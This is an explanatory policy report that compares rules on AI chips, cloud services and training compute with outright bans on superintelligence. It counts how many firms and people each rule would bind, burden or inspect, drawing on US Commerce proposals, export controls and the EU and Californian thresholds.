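# How many actors an AI prohibition regulates: rules on chips, clouds and training runs compared with capability bans

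## Input rules, capability bans and four ways to count the people they regulate

An AI prohibition is a law that forbids people to build or use certain AI systems. It can take two forms. An *input rule* restricts something developers need to build the system, such as specialised chips, rented computing power or a very large training run. A *capability ban* forbids the system itself, defined by what it can do, regardless of how developers build it.

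Drafts of both exist. Cut down to a sentence each, they read roughly as follows:

- No one may train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations.
- No person or entity may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.

The training cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The treaty would also require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips from 2022 that are commonly used to compare hardware. The ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks) follows Sanders and Casar's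 summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that the two members of the US Congress announced in September 2026. Earlier, in March, Senator Sanders had introduced an input rule, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres.

As worded, the cap and the ban both bind everyone, although the cap may seem to regulate only a few large firms. A schoolteacher who carried out a run of 10²⁵ operations would break the cap just as a large laboratory would, but she has no means of getting the chips. Whether she must file paperwork and whether she will be inspected are separate questions. Sorting out these questions requires some knowledge of how a large model is made and who handles it along the way.

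### From the chip-making machine to the trained model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the supply chain for AI computing as it stood at the start of 2024. The chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to fabricate the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that go into data centres. AI data centres are industrial buildings, sometimes the size of several football fields, with heavy power and cooling equipment. Meta, Google and Amazon are big enough to own theirs, but most other developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider and use them remotely. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that rental business.

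Chips that work together on one task form a *cluster*. They are usually in the same building, because moving data over long distances takes time, but Sastry and colleagues use the word for any computing that functions as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. A legal limit on the chips in one building would therefore miss a cluster spread over two.

The developer trains the model on the cluster. A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the computer repeatedly runs large amounts of text or other data through the model, compares the model's predictions with the data and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes far more computing than later improvements such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set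 of examples. Each use of the finished model is called an *inference*. A single inference needs very little computing compared with the training run, but hundreds of millions of users can together consume more than training did.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual abbreviation for these operations is FLOP. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance that a car has travelled. The relation is the same as for a car:

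training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision that Sastry and colleagues assume, and they put the share achieved at 30 percent. On those figures, a thousand H100s need about 39 days to complete 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of them would need more than six and a half years. The same sixteen would reach 10²² operations in about 24 days, however. So the owner of the largest unmonitored cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow could cross their approval threshold within a month, while a run of forbidden size would take years. (Less precise arithmetic runs faster and would shorten all of these times.)

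There is no agreed standard for what counts toward a model's total training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act, one of the laws that already contain a compute threshold, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Two regulators acting in good faith could therefore calculate different totals for the same model.

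Rules limit training compute because it loosely tracks a model's ability. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and training compute grow. Performance on particular real tasks improves less smoothly and sometimes jumps. Compute is therefore a proxy for ability, and a drafter who adopts a compute limit accepts some error in exchange for a number that an official can check.

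### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Data and algorithms are as necessary to a model as chips are, but Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the best of the three to regulate, citing four of its properties.

Compute is *detectable*. In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Such a cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its owner needs permits, a grid connection and a large building. A dataset or a training algorithm fits on a disk, which is much easier to hide. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits: an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres do ordinary computing, so an inspector can learn little from a satellite image about the work inside.

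Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, for example by disconnecting them from the network. It is also rival, because capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. An algorithm or a dataset, by contrast, can be kept secret only until someone publishes or steals it. After that, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

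Compute is *quantifiable*. An official can count chips, look up their speed and memory, and use the formula above to work out what a cluster could train in a month. Data and algorithms are harder to measure in ways that bear on a model's capabilities, and researchers' skill is harder still. Sastry and colleagues point out that citation counts, the obvious measure for scientists, favour older people and certain fields.

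Finally, compute comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. The chip industry has several *chokepoints*, stages that developers cannot avoid and few firms control. New firms cannot easily enter these stages, since lithography machines like ASML's took decades and billions of dollars to develop. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues cite a count of the manufacturers of goods with both civilian and weapons uses that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 makers, while some steps in chip production have only one. The supply of data is not concentrated in this way, since developers collect much of it from the public internet.

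These four properties are linked. Officials can find, count and withhold chips partly because so few firms make them, and all three tasks would become harder if production spread to many firms.

Sastry and colleagues also rated the output of training, the finished model, on the same four scales. They scored it high for concentration, medium for excludability, and low for both detectability and quantifiability. These ratings are awkward for anyone drafting a capability ban, because such a ban forbids the finished model itself. Two practices add to the difficulty. Some developers release *open weights*, publishing the model's numbers so that anyone can run or modify it. Others use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both let people gain a capability without repeating the training run that first produced it. Sastry and colleagues judge that once weights are public,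 an individual with moderate knowledge of machine learning can bypass the computing requirement altogether.

The ratings are specialists' judgements rather than measurements. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company with a stake in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, called suspicion about this "healthy". A later survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), repeats the claim that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but objects that existing policies assume technical controls without showing that they work.

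### Four counts

The question of how many people a prohibition regulates has at least four answers. "Person" here includes companies, as it generally does in law.

- **Persons bound** are all those who would break the law by doing the forbidden thing.
- **Duty holders** must do something even if they would never dream of breaking the ban: register, file reports, check the identity of customers.
- **Persons inspected** are those whom the authority in fact examines.
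- **Capable actors** have the hardware, money and skill to do the forbidden thing.

The U.S. law against building nuclear weapons shows how much the four counts can differ. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code makes it a crime "for any person, inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly take part in developing, making, possessing or using an atomic weapon. Congress added the phrase about location in 2004. A separate clause limits U.S. jurisdiction, mainly to acts that affect American commerce, nationals or property, so the statute does not cover quite everyone in the world. The country's residents, including infants, can serve as a minimum count. They numbered 341.8 million in July 2025, according to a Census Bureau estimate that WorldAtlas reproduces in *How Many People Are In The US?*.

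Hardly any of them have a duty to do anything about it. Another section of the same title requires a licence for nuclear production and utilization facilities, such as reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, reported in early 2025 that more than 300 licensees declare their stocks and transfers of nuclear material to a national database and reconcile the figures at least once a year. The number of duty holders is more than 17,000 if it includes everyone licensed by federal or state authorities for medical, academic, industrial and general uses of nuclear materials, though few of those licences have much to do with nuclear weapons. Anyone who quotes a number of duty holders should therefore say which duty they mean.

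Inspection narrows the field again. In its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, the NRC listed 162 security inspections for 2025, all of them at nuclear power plants or at the two fuel plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, that hold licences to process large quantities of highly enriched uranium or similar material. The year before there had been 180; a lapse in government funding interrupted the work in 2025. These are visits, and one plant receives several. The commercial reactors belong to 21 parent companies, so for this purpose the persons inspected come to a few dozen organisations. (Inspectors also make several hundred visits a year to hospitals and other holders of licensed materials, which a broader count would include.)

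*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states and no private group. Nine is a lower limit on the number of capable actors, since some states without weapons could presumably build them. Eight of the nine are foreign governments, on which an American criminal statute has little practical effect.

The people bound thus outnumber the duty holders by about a million to one, and the known capable actors by tens of millions to one. The proportions are similar worldwide. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards for 190 states, and its inspectors carried out a little over 3,000 checks at about 1,300 sites.

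A ban can therefore bind everyone without being hard to enforce. The United States can forbid 340 million people to build a nuclear bomb and leave nearly all of them alone, because a bomb needs material that very few of them can get. For a capability ban on AI, the size of the population matters less than whether some ingredient of the forbidden system is as scarce as enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues think that computing power comes close. They compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They say the comparison fails in two ways. Chips give off no radiation, so a border guard cannot find them with a detector. More seriously, anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, while a bomb still has to be built from its design.

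### Few suppliers or every route

Two arguments compete over how to write the law. The first is that enforcement is cheap where only a few actors can do the dangerous thing or supply the means for it. Scher and colleagues consider their training cap practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the organisations with the most computing power are generally also the best able to bear scrutiny, since compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spend on development. Governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight, so a firm that refused would be short of hardware before any court heard the case. Small companies, universities and individual researchers would fall below the threshold and have no contact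 with the regulator.

An agency can tell from a short list of duty holders how many parties it has to check, but not how hard it will be to establish what each of them is doing. The list also doesn't show the amount of *leakage*, the forbidden activity that continues through suppliers, places or methods outside the rule.

The opposing argument is that input rules leak, and that only a ban on the result covers every route to it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) favours governing compute but gives an example of the problem. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ training operations. It is not dangerous, but a dangerous system of the same size would fall well under a cap of 10²⁴. Lowering the cap far enough to catch such a system would also catch a great many harmless models. Open weights,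 distillation and using more compute when a model runs are other ways around a cap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of proposals for governing inference, finds that the most recent writers it covers agree that capability and computing power are becoming less closely linked at that stage. A model that works longer on each answer can do more than its training compute would suggest.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. Their treaty also prohibits certain kinds of AI research, because better algorithms would let developers build increasingly capable models without exceeding 10²⁴ operations. This ban applies to what people work on, regardless of what machines they own. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to leave it out.

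The wording of a capability ban covers all of these routes. Whether the ban stops anyone from using them depends on someone finding the trained model in time, and Sastry and colleagues rated trained models as hard to detect and measure. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to step in before a dangerous system exists. If training has already produced a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, controlling training runs is no longer enough, and regulators would also have to supervise inference, by more invasive means.

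## Counting the chip makers, cloud providers and data-centre owners that input rules reach

An input rule can apply at any point in the supply chain, from the Dutch company that builds lithography machines to a small firm that resells server time. The number of companies it regulates depends mostly on which point the drafter picks. A rule at the lithography end would cover a single company, while the US Commerce Department once estimated that a rule on cloud services might cover as many as 1,837 companies in the United States alone.

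### The supply chain, stage by stage

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, although Nikon and Canon in Japan and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment in China make older types. A rule at this stage can bar ASML from selling machines or servicing those it has already sold. The rule has to bind only one company, but that company is Dutch, so other governments need the Netherlands to cooperate. The Dutch government has withheld licences to export extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019.

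Three companies fabricate chips at the leading edge: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue at about 70 percent in the second quarter of 2025. SMIC, the largest Chinese fabricator, had about 5 percent and has to work without ASML's best machines. US export law already requires fabricators to find out who designed a chip, and for what purpose, before making it. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they have certain kinds of evidence to the contrary. The companies that package and test finished chips have a similar duty, and there are more of them.

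An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research estimated SK Hynix's share at a little over 60 percent in the second quarter of 2025. ChangXin Memory Technologies is the main Chinese company trying to catch up. A rule can also require memory makers to refuse certain buyers.

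Chip design has more entrants. Nvidia is the largest seller by far, and AMD offers a competing line. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design chips mainly for their own data centres, usually with help from Broadcom or Marvell. These are the eight principal firms outside China, leaving out start-ups and minor sellers. Chinese designers include Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, and Alibaba and Baidu also have chip units. A rule can require a designer to refuse a sale, or to register each chip and record who buys it. A rule on sales would not cover a company that keeps the chips it designs, but a chip register would.

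Among cloud companies, Amazon received 29 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead in China. There is also a fast-changing group of smaller companies that mostly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands. The research firm SemiAnalysis listed 209 providers of AI chips for rent in late 2025, including the large clouds. A rule can require any of these companies to identify its customers, report very large training jobs or cut a customer off.

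Some owners of large clusters rent out little or none of their capacity. Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. ByteDance is a large owner in China that also runs a cloud business. Governments and universities also own supercomputers. A rule on owners would most naturally require them to report where their clusters are and how powerful they are.

| Stage | Firms outside China | Main Chinese firms | What a rule can demand |
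|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1 | No commercial seller | Refuse to sell or service a machine |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 3 | SMIC | Check the chip's designer; refuse an order |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | ChangXin Memory Technologies | Refuse a sale |
| AI chip design | About 8 | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads | Refuse a sale; register each chip |
| Large clouds | 3 or 4 | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Identify customers; report large training runs |
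| All clouds renting AI chips | About 200, including some Chinese firms | As above, with smaller firms | The same |
| Owners of clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s | 0 to 15 in the US (2024 estimate) | ByteDance, Alibaba and others may qualify | Report the cluster's location and power |
| Anyone selling cloud infrastructure, including resellers | 25 to 1,837 in the US (2024 estimate) | Outside that estimate | Identify every foreign customer |

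The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some companies more than once. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out and owns some of the largest clusters. The four stages from lithography to chip design contain fourteen firms outside China, counting each firm once. The last two rows come from the Commerce Department's estimates for two rules it proposed in 2024.

### Checking the customers of every cloud

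In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal was aimed mainly at hackers, who rent American servers, attack someone and move to new servers before investigators can trace them. President Trump had ordered such checks in January 2021. An order by President Biden in October 2023 added a second purpose, which was to make cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

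The definition of the regulated service was very broad, covering any product that offers "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" on which customers can run software they choose. It included free trials and virtual private servers, which are slices of a single physical machine and are sold by many small web hosts. The requirement to report AI training would have applied only above technical limits that the department planned to set later. The identity check had no minimum size, so a foreign student renting a server for a personal website would have needed the same kind of check as a company renting ten thousand chips.

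The duty also affected American customers. To know whom to verify, a provider would have to work out whether each customer, and anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it, was American. Once the provider had reasonably established that they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply to that account.

For its low estimate of the number of providers, the Bureau counted a core group of about 25 companies and assumed that no American firm resold their services. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, giving 1,837. It said most resellers would probably be unaffected because they do not sell cloud infrastructure, but it had no data on how many do. About 99 percent of the resellers had 500 or fewer employees. In the section on paperwork, the Bureau used 929 firms, close to the midpoint between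 its low and high estimates of how many firms it expected to run an identity programme.

The number of regulated companies could exceed the high estimate of 1,837. Web hosts and data-centre companies belong to a different statistical category from telecommunications resellers, and the Bureau chose the hosts' category as the best fit for its next AI proposal eight months later. Small American hosts outside the core group of 25 might therefore appear in neither estimate. The range also leaves out foreign resellers of American cloud services, who would have needed their own identity programmes. The Bureau could not estimate how many there were, because only the American providers know. The range of 25 to 1,837 is best read as a sign that the Bureau did not know how many companies it was about to regulate.

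The cost estimates range even more widely, from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The two ends use different discount rates for one-off costs, but this makes little difference. The breakdown below uses a 7 percent rate throughout.

| Yearly cost to American providers | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the identity programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
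| Certifying compliance each year | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| One-off costs, spread over ten years | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The high total is about 620 times the low one. The number of firms accounts for a factor of 73, and heavier work per firm accounts for the remaining factor of about eight. For verification, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that a manager needs about twenty minutes to check a new customer, at a cost of $39. In the low case, 20 firms each open 100 accounts a year that need checking; in the high case, 1,837 firms each open 1,000. The low case gives the whole American cloud industry only 2,000 new foreign accounts a year, which seems far too few when a handful of very large companies serve customers around the world. The high case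 probably includes too many firms, since most telecommunications resellers would have had nothing to check. Its total is about $93,000 per firm per year, which is trivial for Amazon but serious for a company with ten employees.

The government's own costs were small by comparison, though the published total is wrong. The Bureau put them at $409,200, but its inputs (500 notifications, each taking two officials ten hours at $102.30 an hour) multiply to about $1.02 million.

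### Industry's objections to customer checks

The Bureau had asked for views on the idea in 2021 and received 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed the burden expected it to be considerable. Some said the checks would fail because skilled attackers can get past them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, at least if the government used a further power in the proposal to ban accounts from particular countries or persons. Many wanted the definition to be as broad as possible to catch more abuse, while others feared it would cover companies that sell finished software over the internet but no raw computing.

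To limit costs, the Bureau let each provider fit its programme to its size and risks, and let a reseller adopt the programme of the company whose services it resold. A provider that could show good security practices against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The Bureau sided with those who wanted a broad definition, and it declined to exempt small firms, reasoning that attackers would simply go to the exempt providers. That reasoning is sound for hackers, who need only one server, but much weaker for someone who wants to train a frontier model, because a small reseller seldom has thousands of AI chips to rent. An identity check designed for both threats therefore regulates as many companies as one designed for hackers alone.

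Officials said in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement of the proposal that other industries already have to know their customers. The comparison with banks, for example, is fair for the check itself, but banks needed licences and supervisors long before they had to verify identities, and a company selling virtual servers needs neither.

A second round of comments closed on 29 April 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include both global cloud companies and businesses that depend on them, accepted the national-security aim. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their own AI models when deciding whether a training run has to be reported. The provider would then only need to collect a signed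 form, but the report would be only as reliable as the customer, and a customer who intends to break a prohibition would sign a false certification.

### Reporting the largest training runs and clusters

The department's second proposal took the opposite approach and set the bar so high that almost nobody would reach it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) appeared in September 2024, in volume 89 of the Federal Register (2024) at page 73612. It had two triggers. A person in the United States would have to notify the government each quarter after doing either of these things, or planning to do so within six months:

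- training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, whose machines are connected by data-centre links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster of H100s reaches the second trigger at roughly 101,000 chips, based on each chip's top speed of about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would be enough. The proposal ruled out the common practice of inflating a chip's speed by counting calculations it skips because they involve zeros. But it did not fix the number of bits, which left room for a dispute over a factor of two. A drafter can avoid this by naming the numerical format.

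Each trigger covers cases the other would miss. A cluster just fast enough to meet the cluster trigger, running at 30 percent of its top speed, needs about 39 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. Without that trigger, the government would learn of such a cluster only when its owner planned a run that large. The training-run trigger covers developers who could otherwise avoid reporting by using a cluster of 50,000 chips for three months. The limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would place on unmonitored hardware is less than 1/6,000 of the cluster trigger.

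According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them rich technology companies. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. Each company would have sent the quarterly notice and then had 30 days to answer questions about planned training, the protection of the model's weights and safety test results. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

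The thresholds alone keep the number of duty holders small. The proposal applied to every US citizen and permanent resident, every organisation formed under American law and anyone located in the country, and "company" could include a university. It therefore bound hundreds of millions of persons, at most 15 of whom were duty holders.

The range starts at zero because the legal thresholds were above "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024. The Bureau expected more companies to cross them as AI advanced, but it also planned to revise the technical conditions, which might keep the number down. Estimates like this therefore go out of date quickly.

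Neither proposal seems to have become law. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no progress on the identity proposal after comments closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a database of AI laws, still listed it as unenacted in March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025. A further order, which CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the US Code, told agencies to identify actions taken under the revoked order that hindered the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. That removed the political basis of the reporting proposal and of the part of the identity proposal that dealt with AI training. Trump had issued the original order on checking foreign customers in his first term, so it did not depend on Biden's.

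The government did get one set of answers, from a mandatory survey that the Bureau sent in January 2024, before it proposed the regular reports. The survey went to companies the Bureau had identified as developing the largest models or planning to. The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the president to demand information from industry. A regulator that can already name the companies a rule would probably cover can write to them individually without waiting for a general rule.

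### Chip export controls and the rule of November 2026

The two failed proposals would mostly have collected information. Export controls go further, because they forbid a sale unless the government licenses it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it has repeatedly changed whom the restrictions affect.

A control based on destination is easy to avoid if a Chinese company can take delivery in another country. So in November 2023 the Bureau also began to require licences to supply companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese for this purpose.

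The rule's status later became uncertain. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. This left exporters unsure which of the older controls had survived. The Bureau settled the point about headquarters only on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a note on the guidance by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force.

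Meanwhile the government had relaxed its policy on direct sales. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to export some chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, as an example. The conditions impose duties on people who had none before. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also requires the applicant to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is headquartered there.

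Outside such licences, renting remained the larger gap. A Chinese developer that could not buy restricted chips could use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. Two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to address this. Gottheimer complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but because reporting would be voluntary, this provision would not place a legal duty on any company.

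The administration then acted through the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

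Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its score is the same for both, and the measure avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 reporting proposal.

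A threshold of 760 chips is more than 130 times lower than the cluster trigger of 2024, and a great many data centres are larger than that. The rule does not cover all of them, because it counts only the computing that they provide to companies from the listed countries. It adds several groups of people to those whom export controls already affected:

- Owners and operators of data centres outside the United States now have to know where their customers' ultimate parent companies are based. If a data centre starts with other customers and later begins to serve Chinese ones above the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even someone who had no part in the original purchase.
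- Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they risk being refused chips in future.
- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely places for diversion to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt there if the exporter files reports.
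- Fabricators and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from certain foreign designers is harmless.

The rule excludes the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Following an executive order, the regulation uses "Super Intelligence" wherever older ones used "Artificial Intelligence". The term therefore covers ordinary AI chips and models in current US export law, so a statute banning superintelligence would need its own definition.

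The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. The argument is hard to fault if the older controls were meant to deny computing power, since a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one in its own building. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the level of the threshold and on how the rule adds up computing across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole. An operator with several sites has to work out whether they count as one, and may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The firm also says some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access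 deals are contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, after the rule has taken effect.

### Why the count jumps between stages

The number of firms at each stage of the supply chain largely reflects what it costs to enter. A new memory maker needs factories, whereas a cloud reseller needs only a contract with a larger cloud and a way to take payments. Drafters can therefore list in advance the firms that a rule on chip making will bind. For a rule on cloud services they have to describe the kind of firm covered, and any description broad enough to prevent evasion will include firms they have never heard of.

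The stage with the fewest firms is not always the best one to regulate, because firms further down the chain are more numerous but know more about how the chips are used. ASML knows which fabricator bought a machine, but not what someone will train years later on the chips it helps to make. Nvidia may know a chip's first buyer but may not know its second, and smugglers exploit that gap. The cloud company deals with the person using the chips today and can cut that person off within minutes. A lithography rule is easy to administer but very blunt. It can keep a whole country from making the best chips, but it cannot block forbidden training runs while allowing other uses of those chips, such as weather forecasting.

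The three US rules suggest that the number of actors regulated depends less on the stage a rule targets than on how the drafter defines the regulated activity at that stage. All three concern data centres and the people who use them. The identity proposal had no minimum size and could have reached 1,837 American firms. The reporting proposal began at about 101,000 H100s and would have reached 15 at most. The remote-access rule begins at about 760, but only for customers from certain countries, so the number of duty holders depends on how many data centres around the world serve those customers on that scale. Some operators will have to investigate their customers just to find out that no licence is needed, and the count should include these operators too.

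A prohibition on training dangerous models could compromise by requiring identity checks only of customers who rent a large amount of AI computing. A limit near the November rule's 760 H100s would still cover anyone who used a single provider to train a model at the cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than about seven weeks. Nearly all of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers would fall outside the rule, as would the foreign student and the personal website. But customers could divide their orders. Someone who rents 500 chips from each of four unconnected clouds stays below the limit with each. Training a single model across the four would be slower and more awkward than using one cluster, but no provider would see more than a quarter of the work. To detect this, providers would have to report smaller rentals to an authority that could compare them, which would increase the number of duty holders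 again.

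## Counting the developers that training-run limits cover

A compute threshold applies to the whole training run, so a developer who splits one run across four clouds must still count the compute used on all of them. Legislators set the threshold as a number of operations, and how high they set it largely determines how many developers have duties. Converting that number into chips gives a first idea of who those developers are.

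### From operations to chips

Suppose that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and that a developer is willing to train for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then contributes 8.64 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 11,600 chips. This speed is an optimistic assumption, because it requires using 8-bit numbers at about half the chip's top speed. At the lower speed assumed by Sastry and colleagues (16-bit numbers, 30 percent of top speed), the developer needs about 3.4 times as many chips. The prices below are based on the estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

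| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 100 days, fast assumption | H100s for 100 days, cautious assumption | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 390,000 | $3.6 billion to $12 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 39,000 | $360 million to $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 3,900 | $36 million to $120 million |
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 390 | $3.6 million to $12 million |
| 10²³ | 12 | 39 | $360,000 to $1.2 million |
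| 10²² | 1 or 2 | 4 | $36,000 to $120,000 |

Renting chips costs much less than buying them for a single run. At an illustrative rate of $3 per chip per hour, 10²⁴ operations would cost between $0.8 million and $2.8 million, which a well-funded start-up or a national research institute could pay. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a very rich company, while a graduate student could manage 10²² with a few borrowed chips. A developer can also halve the number of chips needed by training for 200 days instead of 100.

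### Thresholds in European, Californian and New York law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

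California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

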